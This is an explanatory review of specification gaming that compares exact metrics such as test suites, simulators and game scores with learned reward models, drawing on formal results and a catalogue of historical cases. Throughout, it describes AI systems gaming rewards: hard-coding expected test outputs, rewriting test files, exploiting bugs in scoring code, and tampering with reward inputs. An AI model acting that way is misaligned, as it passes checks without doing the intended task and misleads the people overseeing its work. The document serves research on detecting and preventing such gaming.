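# Specification gaming under exact metrics and under learned rewards

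## What counts as an exact metric and what counts as a learned reward

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without doing what its designer wanted. It turns up wherever people train or test AI systems by score. Sometimes an ordinary program computes the score by running tests, reading a timer or comparing an answer with a key. Sometimes another AI model estimates it, after training on human judgements of what makes a good answer. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of around 60 examples and describes cases with both kinds of score.

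In one small case, no part of the score was learned. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave an automated repair system a buggy sorting program, along with tests that checked whether the output was in sorted order. The system produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from research on evolutionary algorithms, explains that the tests scored an empty list as not being out of order. An empty list has no numbers, so none can be larger than the number after it. The researchers had not tested the other requirement of sorting, that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

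### Proxies, policies and rewards

The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. In the sorting case it was a program that sorts. A *proxy* is any computable score that stands in for the intended objective, such as the test for sorted order. An *exact metric* is a proxy that a program computes without any parameters fitted to data. Examples include test suites, timers, compilers, simulators and proof checkers. A *learned reward* is a proxy that a trained model computes. It doesn't matter who wrote the program that computes the score. If a language model drafts a test suite and the tests then run as ordinary code, the score is still an exact metric, though perhaps a poor one.

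Reinforcement learning is the usual way to turn a score into behaviour. The model in training, called the *policy*, is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The policy produces some outputs, the scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that outputs with higher rewards become more probable. Then the cycle repeats with fresh outputs. In the notation of Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the policy answers a prompt x with a response y, and training maximises

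J(θ) = E[R(x, y)],

the average reward R over prompts and sampled responses, where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. Whether the response is actually correct appears nowhere in the formula. A *verifier* is a program or model that accepts or rejects an output, and if it accepts a wrong response (a *false positive*), that response counts for exactly as much as a right one. Average reward can therefore rise while correctness falls. The opposite mistake, rejecting a right response, is a *false negative*.

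In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Engineers fit a reward model to predict those choices, and the reward model then scores the policy's outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and its verdict is the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a technical report on a family of open language models, introduced RLVR as the existing RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. Training maximises the average of

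v(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The function v is 10 if the program marks the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The other term penalizes drift from the model that training started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For school arithmetic problems, the program extracts the final number in the response and compares it with the answer key. About half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a limit on length.

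*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, credits RLVR with removing the subjectivity and data-collection cost of RLHF, along with the reward-model training stage. But RLVR changes only the reward term in the objective. Training still pushes the policy to raise its score, and the same penalty constrains the policy.

### Three senses of "exact"

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) says, "In mathematics and code the verifier is exact." The sentence is typical of the field, and "exact" can mean three things: the score is deterministic, so the same output always gets the same number; the score has no fitted parameters; or the score matches what the designer wants.

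Fitted parameters distinguish learned rewards from exact metrics better than determinism does. A reward model with frozen weights is deterministic, apart from some hardware rounding, even though training produced all of its parameters. A measurement can also lack fitted parameters without being deterministic, as with a stopwatch, which gives a slightly different reading on every run.

Neither property makes a metric match what its designer wants. The sorted-order test had both, and a useless program passed it. Arunkumar and colleagues found the same problem in their own experiment, where they trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to explain the decisions of access-control programs, which allow or block an action according to ten features of the situation. A good explanation cites the features that settled the decision. One of the rewards was a hand-written formula for *sufficiency*,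 the degree to which the cited features determine the decision regardless of the other features' values. Citing another feature can never lower sufficiency, so the model learned to cite features it didn't need. One explanation from late in training cites eight features when only three determine the decision.

The sufficiency score finished at 0.940, while the true score, which also penalizes explanations for irrelevant features, fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained the same model directly on the true score, it rose to about 0.87, so the task was learnable and the problem was the sufficiency formula. In all ten replication runs with other set-ups, training on the sufficiency score produced a worse model than training on the true score, though the size of the gap varied a good deal. These results come from one narrow task and a small model, but they are enough to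 refute the idea that a deterministic formula with no learned components is safe from gaming.

Programs can also reject correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematical answers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers recognised only about 86% of the correct answers, because hand-written rules often fail to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A policy can't use these false negatives to get an easy reward, but they are still a gap between the check and the goal.

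The third sense does sometimes hold. If the goal is to draw a box around an object in a picture, and the score is the overlap between that box and the correct one, the score covers almost everything the designer wants. But such goals are narrow, and someone still has to supply the correct box.

### Scores that are part program, part model

Many current rewards combine the two. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of written criteria, each with a weight. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model judge is given the prompt, the response and one criterion, and decides whether the response satisfies it. A fixed calculation then combines the verdicts into a single score. For example, a medical answer might earn 3 points for naming the right drug, 2 for the dose and 1 for advice on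 when to see a doctor. If the judge finds the drug and the advice but no dose, the answer scores 4 out of 6.

The addition is exact, but a trained model produces the verdicts being added, so the result is a learned reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also tested a variant that lets the judge weigh the criteria. In either version, the checklist may omit something that matters, as the sorting tests did. A longer checklist can help with omissions, but the judge may still credit a criterion that the response does not meet.

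Another mixture puts a rule-based check in front of a model. Huang and colleagues checked each mathematical answer with rules, then used a language model to recheck only the answers the rules had rejected, so that correct answers in unusual formats could be accepted. On a fixed set of answers, this raised the share of correct answers recognised by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

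An answer passes if either the rules or the model accepts it, so a policy can learn during training to fool the model without satisfying the rules. Huang and colleagues saw this happen with some of the models they tried. For the purposes of gaming, such a chain is a learned reward, no matter how many answers the rules handle. If both parts had to accept, a cheating answer would have to get past the rules too, but the chain would also reject every correct answer that the rules wrongly reject.

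### Is a program harder to game?

Practitioners have good reasons to prefer a program as the scorer. Verma's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that a program which runs tests "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can". A reward model approximates human judgement, and a policy can exploit errors in the approximation. A program also takes little compute to run, and an engineer who knows what it computes can reason about which behaviour it will encourage.

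*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the case more strongly, naming the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage of RLVR over RLHF. It leaves one failure mode, solutions that pass verification without being correct. This is a large exception, and it includes the empty list.

Verma is more careful and warns that a verifiable reward can still be gameable. The handbook rates tasks by how far the check is from the goal. Matching a mathematical answer gets a low rating. Checking whether an agent has completed a web form gets a high one, as do rewards for how a search agent behaves, such as the cost and redundancy of its searches. Programs compute all of these scores, so on Verma's account their resistance to gaming depends on how close each check is to the goal.

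*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, starts instead from human intent, which nobody can measure directly. Every verifier is therefore a proxy for intent, whether it is an executable test or a reward model. People rarely manage to state everything they want, and often notice an omission only when they see a counterexample. Optimisation widens the gap between score and intent, because the policy learns to exploit the places where they diverge. The paper, whose training experiments mostly concern remedies, concludes that reward hacking is inevitable under sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective.

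It also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory which implies that no single program can decide, for every program, whether that program behaves in some specified non-trivial way. This is weaker support than it looks, because a correct check of one particular program may still be possible without a universal checker.

The two positions overlap more than their main claims suggest. *The Verification Horizon* rates unit tests as relatively robust but notes that they cover only a small part of intent, and it rates language-model judges as closer to intent but easier to exploit. Verma could accept most of that. The two disagree mainly about strong policies. A fixed exact metric could guide training for a long time if its program has few errors and they are hard to reach, but if a capable policy finds whatever errors exist, having fewer of them only delays the exploitation.

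### What "reward hacking" refers to

Part of the disagreement in this literature is about words. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms, and sorts cases by whether the flaw is in the scoring rule or in an environment whose bugs let the agent bypass the task. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online essay, suggests keeping "reward hacking" for *misspecified-reward exploitation*, where training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the training reward scored it highly. The essay distinguishes this from *task gaming*, where a model cheats on a task described to it in a prompt.

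Exploiting a reward and cheating on a stated task often coincide, as when a model learns to hard-code the expected test results because doing so earned reward in training. But either can happen without the other. A model that learns to flatter users because its reward model gave flattery higher scores has exploited a reward without cheating on any stated task. A model can also pick up a habit of cheating from training documents about reward hacking, without ever being rewarded for cheating.

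Common usage of "reward hacking" is looser. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the term to models that exploit bugs in the evaluation group's scoring code during tests. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses it more broadly still, without requiring reinforcement learning. Rogero's example is an image model that was supposed to detect pneumonia but instead identified scans from hospitals with more pneumonia cases. The US standards agency NIST ties "reward hacking" to reinforcement learning and writes of models that "cheat" on evaluations. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note both the strict and the looser usage. They count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and an evaluation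 function scores it highly, whether or not that function was used to train the model.

If a model rewrites a test file during an evaluation, it has gamed that test. The incident alone does not show that training rewarded cheating, much less whether a program or a model supplied the training reward. "Specification gaming" is therefore the safer general term, and "reward hacking" is better kept for cases in which the proxy is a training reward.

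The distinction between exact metrics and learned rewards matters in practice if they differ in why policies game them, how often, or which remedies work. Gaming might come from something peculiar to trained scorers, such as their mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, or from the gap between almost any proxy and the intended goal. Policies might game programs less often than models on comparable tasks, or just as often. The remedies might also differ. A programmer can add the missing condition to a sorting test in a line or two, while correcting a reward model usually takes new data and another round of training. It is unclear whether either repair holds once the policy starts optimising again.

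## Why a proxy can be gamed whether or not it was learned

A policy can game a proxy when the proxy and the intended objective rank two policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues formalized this idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) and asked when a designer can rule out such reversals. Their answer applies to both test suites and reward models.

### Hackable and unhackable pairs

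Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) the average it earns under the true reward, which expresses the intended objective. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*.

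A pair of rewards is unhackable if one is constant or if both put all policies in the same order. A constant reward gives every policy the same value, so it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, but it also provides no signal for training. Two rewards with the same ordering, such as a reward and its double, never disagree. Skalse and colleagues proved that there are no other unhackable pairs over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem also allows for identical orderings.) A proxy is therefore hackable if it distinguishes between some policies but gives the same value to at least two that the true reward ranks differently.

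A policy's average reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for each action multiplied by how often the policy takes it in that situation. If we treat these frequencies as coordinates, each reward is an even slope with one uphill direction. When the proxy and the true reward have different uphill directions, some small change in the frequencies raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A policy that randomises can always make such a change, because it can shift its probabilities slightly in any direction.

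The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently similar to it. The theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies that score close to the best possible on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

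A proxy can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, when each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms but is worth less to the owner. The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on both rewards, while one that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

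Skalse and colleagues' second theorem states that, for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a missing condition: the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. This excludes sets of two policies, where any two non-constant rewards rank the policies either identically or in opposite orders. Even the corrected theorem guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists, and gives no reason to think that the proxy a designer has written is unhackable.

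Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability and their proofs do not refer to how the proxy was made. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that nobody can safely optimise them. By the same theorem, a hand-written formula is also hackable unless it orders policies exactly as the true reward does.

### The same arithmetic with tests and with a learned score

A language model does not quite meet the theorem's conditions. It has billions of adjustable parameters, but there are far more possible responses, so training can't adjust the probability of each response independently. The set of policies the model can reach therefore might not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues found that some infinite policy sets that contain no open set allow a useful unhackable proxy and others don't. A proxy is hackable for a particular model if the model can reach even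 one pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders.

Suppose that a model can write programs in two ways. Its honest programs pass the tests 70% of the time and are right 60% of the time. Its hard-coded programs simply return the outputs that the tests expect. They pass 100% of the time and are right 30% of the time, on tasks where the tests happen to cover every input that matters. If the model hard-codes with probability h, then

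pass rate = 0.7 + 0.3h, and share correct = 0.6 − 0.3h.

Raising h from 0 to 0.5 lifts the pass rate from 70% to 85% and cuts the share of correct programs from 60% to 45%.

If the tests are replaced with a reward model that gives honest programs an average score of 0.7 and hard-coded programs a score of 1, both equations stay the same, and so does the pressure from training. For a policy that chooses between the two styles, the gradient towards hard-coding is h(1 − h) times the difference in average reward, which is 0.3. This gradient does not depend on the shares of correct programs or on how the scorer works.

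A real reward model might score hard-coded programs differently than a test suite does. It might give them 0.4 because they look suspicious, and training would then push the policy away from them. But that is a difference in the scores given to particular outputs. If exact metrics and learned rewards differ in how easily policies game them, the difference must come from those scores or from how easily a policy can find the outputs with inflated scores.

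### Four sources of error

A proxy can rank policies wrongly for four reasons.

The designer may have chosen the wrong quantity. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, which the program measured correctly, and the agent collected the reward by flipping the block over. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues, who divide such mistakes further into three kinds. A proxy can give the right considerations the wrong weights, use a different measure for the same concept, or cover too little of the situation.

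The program may not compute the quantity the designer chose. For example, a designer who wants to know how far a robot would walk may use a simulator with faulty physics. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies this kind of error with the reward held fixed. It calls two models of how the world responds to actions *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This definition has the same form as hackability. An error in the simulated physics can reverse the ranking even when the reward formula is perfect. The guarantee for finite sets of policies also fails here, since the paper gives a finite case in which every interesting pair of world models is exploitable.

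A fitted model may estimate the chosen quantity badly. Its training labels may be wrong, as when human evaluators mistook a simulated hand hovering between the camera and an object for one grasping it. Even if the labels are right, the model may generalise poorly to outputs unlike those it was trained on.

Finally, the agent may be able to alter the scoring process. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set the score directly.

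Of the four errors, only estimation error requires a learned model, but a learned reward can suffer from the other three as well. If a designer wants true answers but trains a reward model to predict which answers people like, the model measures the wrong quantity however well it fits. Replacing the model with a program removes the estimation error, but the program may measure something even further from what the designer wants.

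### Goodhart's law and tampering

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four kinds, with examples ranging from school grades to wind speed.

In the *regressional* kind, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for high noise. If the goal and the noise follow identical bell curves centred on zero, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. In this simple form, though, candidates with higher scores are still better on average, so selecting for a higher score still improves the goal, but by less than the score rises.

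*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and finds that the shape of the error's distribution determines how strong Goodhart's law is. The law is very weak when errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough that the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top scorers. The paper notes that this could affect essentially any algorithm deployed in a complex environment, "even without machine learning". For example, a simulator with a bug that occasionally returns an enormous speed would have errors of this kind. A pass/fail test's error on one answer can't exceed 1, so its dangers need a separate analysis.

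*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when high scores come from unusual conditions in which the normal relationship between proxy and goal breaks down. A rule fitted to limited data may fail outside the range of those data, or a gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when somebody acts on the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. In the standard story, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

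The four sources of error only partly match these kinds. A wrongly chosen quantity usually leads to extremal Goodhart. In ordinary attempts at stacking, a higher red block means a better result, but this no longer holds when the agent flips the block instead. A faulty program is like the wind gauge, accurate on ordinary inputs and wrong on some unusual ones. A fitted model can be noisy, fail outside its training data, or rely on a correlation that is not causal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how far optimisation against learned rewards can go before quality falls, gives the example of a reward model that scores long answers highly because informative answers tend to be long. Training then makes answers longer without making them more informative.

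Altering the scoring process is causal Goodhart if the policy counts as part of the designer's own machinery, and adversarial Goodhart if it counts as an agent with its own goals. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set the adversarial kind aside because its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. That reason no longer holds, because METR found frontier models exploiting bugs in scoring code in its 2025 evaluations. All four kinds of Goodhart can arise with an exact metric, and random variation in a timer is enough to cause the regressional kind.

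The errors can also be divided into misspecified rewards and tampered ones. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) first treated the two together in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, a *corruption function* turns the true reward in each state of the world into the reward the agent observes. The function can represent a badly designed game score, a hijacked reward signal, or a household robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor.

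Everitt and colleagues (2019) use *reward tampering* only for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, which excludes gaming a reward function that works as built. In their running example, an agent pushes objects around a grid and earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. If the agent changes the reward function so that rocks also earn points, it has tampered with the function. If it feeds the function false information about what is in the goal area, it has tampered with the input. But if the designer forgot to subtract points for rocks and the agent leaves them in the goal area, the reward is misspecified and the agent has not tampered with it.

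Wrong quantities, faulty programs and bad estimates are all forms of misspecification in this sense. Tampering is possible with either kind of scorer, because both run on computers that an agent might reach. A learned reward adds one more target, the human feedback that trains it. Skalse and colleagues consider the boundary between misspecification and tampering somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering if the description of the world's state included the effects of tampering. The boundary is still useful in practice because the two problems need separate fixes. For example, protecting a scoring file doesn't correct a badly chosen score.

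### How training drifts towards accepted errors

The definition of hackability compares policies but does not describe how training moves between them. In September 2026, Moya and colleagues analysed that movement for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. They used *gradient flow*, an idealised form of training in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises average reward fastest.

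Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q). Training raises p, but correctness also depends on q. Writing p′ and q′ for their rates of change, correctness falls while reward rises exactly when

p·q′ > (1 − q)·p′.

The right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses, and the left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of the accepted responses is wrong. In the programming example, assuming the tests accept every correct program, the honest policy has p = 0.7 and q = 1/7. As the model begins to hard-code, the gain is about 0.26 per unit of h and the loss is about 0.56. The gain minus the loss is the slope of −0.3 in the equation for correctness.

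A growing share of accepted errors is therefore not enough to make correctness fall, because acceptance may be rising faster. Moya and colleagues trace the growth of q to two terms. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. The share q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

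The term with q in front is *hack bias*. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to how common they are, so this term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. The other term is *leakage*, which is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For example, learning to produce code in the required format might help a model's hard-coded programs most. Leakage can also be negative, and q shrinks if it is negative enough.

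In Moya and colleagues' simulations of a simple choice problem, the outcome depended heavily on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. When half were wrong, correctness declined throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10%, both reward and correctness improved.

They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning. After reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Cheating was easy because the hint supplied a wrong answer that would pass, and earlier training had included demonstrations of copying it. The experiment shows how far a policy can go wrong when a simple program rewards an exploit it has already learned,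 but it provides little evidence about how often policies discover exploits unaided.

The training record would not have exposed the collapse. The same verifier could be used in two worlds, one where every response it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. Its verdicts would be identical in both, so the model would receive the same updates and produce the same responses. A monitor with access only to the prompts, responses, verdicts and parameters would therefore raise the alarm equally often in both worlds. Moya and colleagues use similar arguments to prove that no such monitor can be guaranteed to identify the wrong responses, and that no correction based only on this record can be guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing correct ones. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model offers no such guarantee either.

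The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues contains an early version of this argument. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, then for each world there is another in which the true reward is reversed and the corruption is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards. A policy that does well in one world does badly in the other. For example, a robot that finds high reward in the shower can't tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

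These limits concern what anyone can learn from the verdicts alone. Someone who knows what sorting means can see that a program returning an empty list doesn't sort, but that knowledge comes from outside the record. Moya and colleagues added outside information by auditing accepted responses for correctness and steering training away from the errors they found. Correctness on the digit task reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The proofs require only a fixed verifier that accepts or rejects. Both a test suite and a language-model judge with frozen weights meet this requirement, but a scorer that its designers revise during training does not.

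### From possible to likely

Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They say their definition is arguably too strict because it counts any pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order, even if training would never encounter them. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters if its reward undervalues doing so.

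*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Given a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The programming example still meets this definition. If all correct programs pass, passing and being correct have a correlation of about 0.8 among honest programs, yet the policy that maximises the pass rate produces correct programs half as often as the honest one. This definition, too, applies whether or not the proxy was learned.

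Even then, training has to find the better-scoring behaviour. The push towards hard-coding in the example was proportional to h(1 − h), which is zero for a model that never hard-codes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small code models on a standard set of tests with naturally occurring errors, which were known to let some wrong programs pass. Over 400 training steps, the share of reward that went to wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of three model families. In the main family, the model finished 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks than one trained on much more extensive tests. The models already produced the same wrong programs before this training, so Zhang concludes that it probably rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to exploit the tests. The models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training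 might give different results.

Error rates alone don't determine whether a proxy will be gamed either. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a noisy verifier and finds a threshold at J = 0, where J is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. When J is positive, wrong answers die out and noise mainly slows learning, but when J is negative, wrong answers take over. Moya and colleagues' digit task doesn't follow this rule. Its verifier accepted every correct answer and rejected some wrong ones, so J was always positive, yet correctness still collapsed. *Rate or Fate?* treats J as fixed, whereas training in the digit task moved the policy towards the wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and J fell from about 0.57 for the initial mix of demonstrations to less than 0.01 at the end.

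Other work on verifier errors supports this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a research synthesis, finds that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) links these worse outcomes to triggers that are easy to learn and conflict with the true reward. Whether a trigger has these properties depends on the task and the policy as well as the scorer, and a program's errors can have such triggers as easily as a reward model's. Skalse and colleagues report that when Pan and colleagues wrote flawed proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, optimisation led to reward hacking in five of them.

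## Simulators and game scores: cases with no learned reward

Researchers recorded specification gaming decades before they began training AI systems on reward models. Krakovna and colleagues keep a public list of cases, the oldest from the early 1980s and the first with a learned reward from 2017. The list exists in two copies. *Specification Gaming Examples* runs to 2021, and a later copy, posted under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, runs to 2023.

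Many of the older cases involve *evolutionary algorithms*, which score a population of candidate designs with a *fitness function*, then copy the best ones with random changes to make the next generation. Other cases come from reinforcement learning on video games. The agent being trained may be a neural network with millions of parameters, but an ordinary program computes its score.

### When the simulated world is wrong

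In 1997, Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A simulator estimated the forces on the plane, hook, cable and pilot, and gentler landings scored higher. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* explains that these controllers produced forces too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded some of the most violent landings as the gentlest, and a reasonable rule of rewarding low forces gave them high scores.

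A similar problem arose during development of the video game NERO, in which players train robot soldiers that evolve as the game runs. Players could put up walls so that the robots would learn to find their way around obstacles. The robots evolved a wiggle that carried them up and over the walls, which met the game's objective of getting through a space with walls in it. A little-known bug in the game engine, the software that simulates movement and collisions, made this possible. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots walked around the walls.

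The third case is an agent that a team at the University of Freiburg evolved to play the Atari game Q\*bert, with the game's own score as the metric. The agent found two bugs. In the first, it lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it and collected the points for the kill, but the game didn't deduct a life, so the agent could repeat this until time ran out. In the second, it completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves, after which the platforms blinked and the agent kept gaining points without advancing to the next level. This second bug raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million, with the game's counter rolling over each time it passed 99,999. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

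Whether the Q\*bert agent failed depends on what the researchers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers often use Atari games to benchmark learning algorithms, and for that purpose an agent that finds a loophole has shown that the algorithm works. The same agent has failed if the goal is to play the game as its designers intended.

Expert knowledge of the simulated system doesn't necessarily prevent such errors. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-vetted model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The algorithm placed every atom at the same point. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next results violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

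### When the score measures the wrong thing

In OpenAI's 2016 demonstration with the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible, but they rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. This happened without a bug because hits, though counted correctly, were a poor measure of progress in the race.

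The blocks were a *shaping reward*, a bonus for steps on the way to a goal. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is *potential-based*. In a potential-based scheme, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the track. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

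These bonuses add up to zero over any closed loop, so circling earns nothing. The points for the green blocks did not cancel out this way. If a loop passes three blocks worth 10 points each, ten loops earn 300 points and leave the boat no closer to the finish. Randlov and Alstrom had run into the same problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for progress towards a goal but subtracted nothing for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal.

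Measuring the final outcome instead of the intermediate steps can fail too. Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump as high as possible, and at first measured the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity. Some creatures evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started out lowest. The highest-scoring creatures now had a heavy head on top of a long pole. Instead of jumping, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times higher.

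One difference between the two mechanisms is whether the exploit would still work if the simulation were accurate. Feldt's controllers would fail, because a real plane stopped with enormous force would break up. A tower would still be tall and a boat could still circle between targets, so better physics would fix only the first kind of error.

The list also includes cases from the physical world, where no simulator can be at fault. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and penalised hits on its bumper sensors, hoping it would learn to avoid obstacles. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. In another case, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to configure a circuit that produces an oscillating signal, but it built a radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers.

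Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant outside simulators because the underlying problem is a false assumption about the environment, and designers make such assumptions about the real world too. For example, someone who builds a system to optimise traffic may assume, without thinking about it, that the traffic-routing software has no security holes.

The oldest case on the list fits neither mechanism. Eurisko was a program that searched for useful heuristics, or rules of thumb, and assigned "worth" values to what it found. One heuristic picked out the new concepts with the highest worth and listed itself as their author, so it received credit for discoveries it had not made. The arithmetic was right and rewarding authorship was sensible, but the heuristics could edit the record of authorship, so the record was false. In the terms Everitt and colleagues introduced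 in 2019, the heuristic tampered with the input to the reward.

### Counting the cases

The list doesn't sort its entries by kind of objective, but the descriptions usually give enough detail to sort them that way. In the table, a case counts as a simulator or game flaw if the exploit depended on a bug or on inaccurate physics.

| Kind of objective | Entries up to 2021 | Entries up to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
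| Hand-written score or rule | 32 | 33 |
| Hand-written score, with a simulator or game flaw | 21 | 21 |
| Learned reward or human judge | 7 | 10 |
| Learned model of the environment | 2 | 2 |
| Language model trained to predict text | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **62** | **69** |

Exact metrics account for 53 of the 62 entries in the earlier copy and 54 of the 69 in the later one. Some entries could be classified differently. For instance, one language model trained on a learned reward produced obscene text because a coding mistake flipped the reward's sign. It counts as a learned-reward case here, although the error was in the code. Reclassifying a few entries would not change the main result that specification gaming doesn't require a learned reward.

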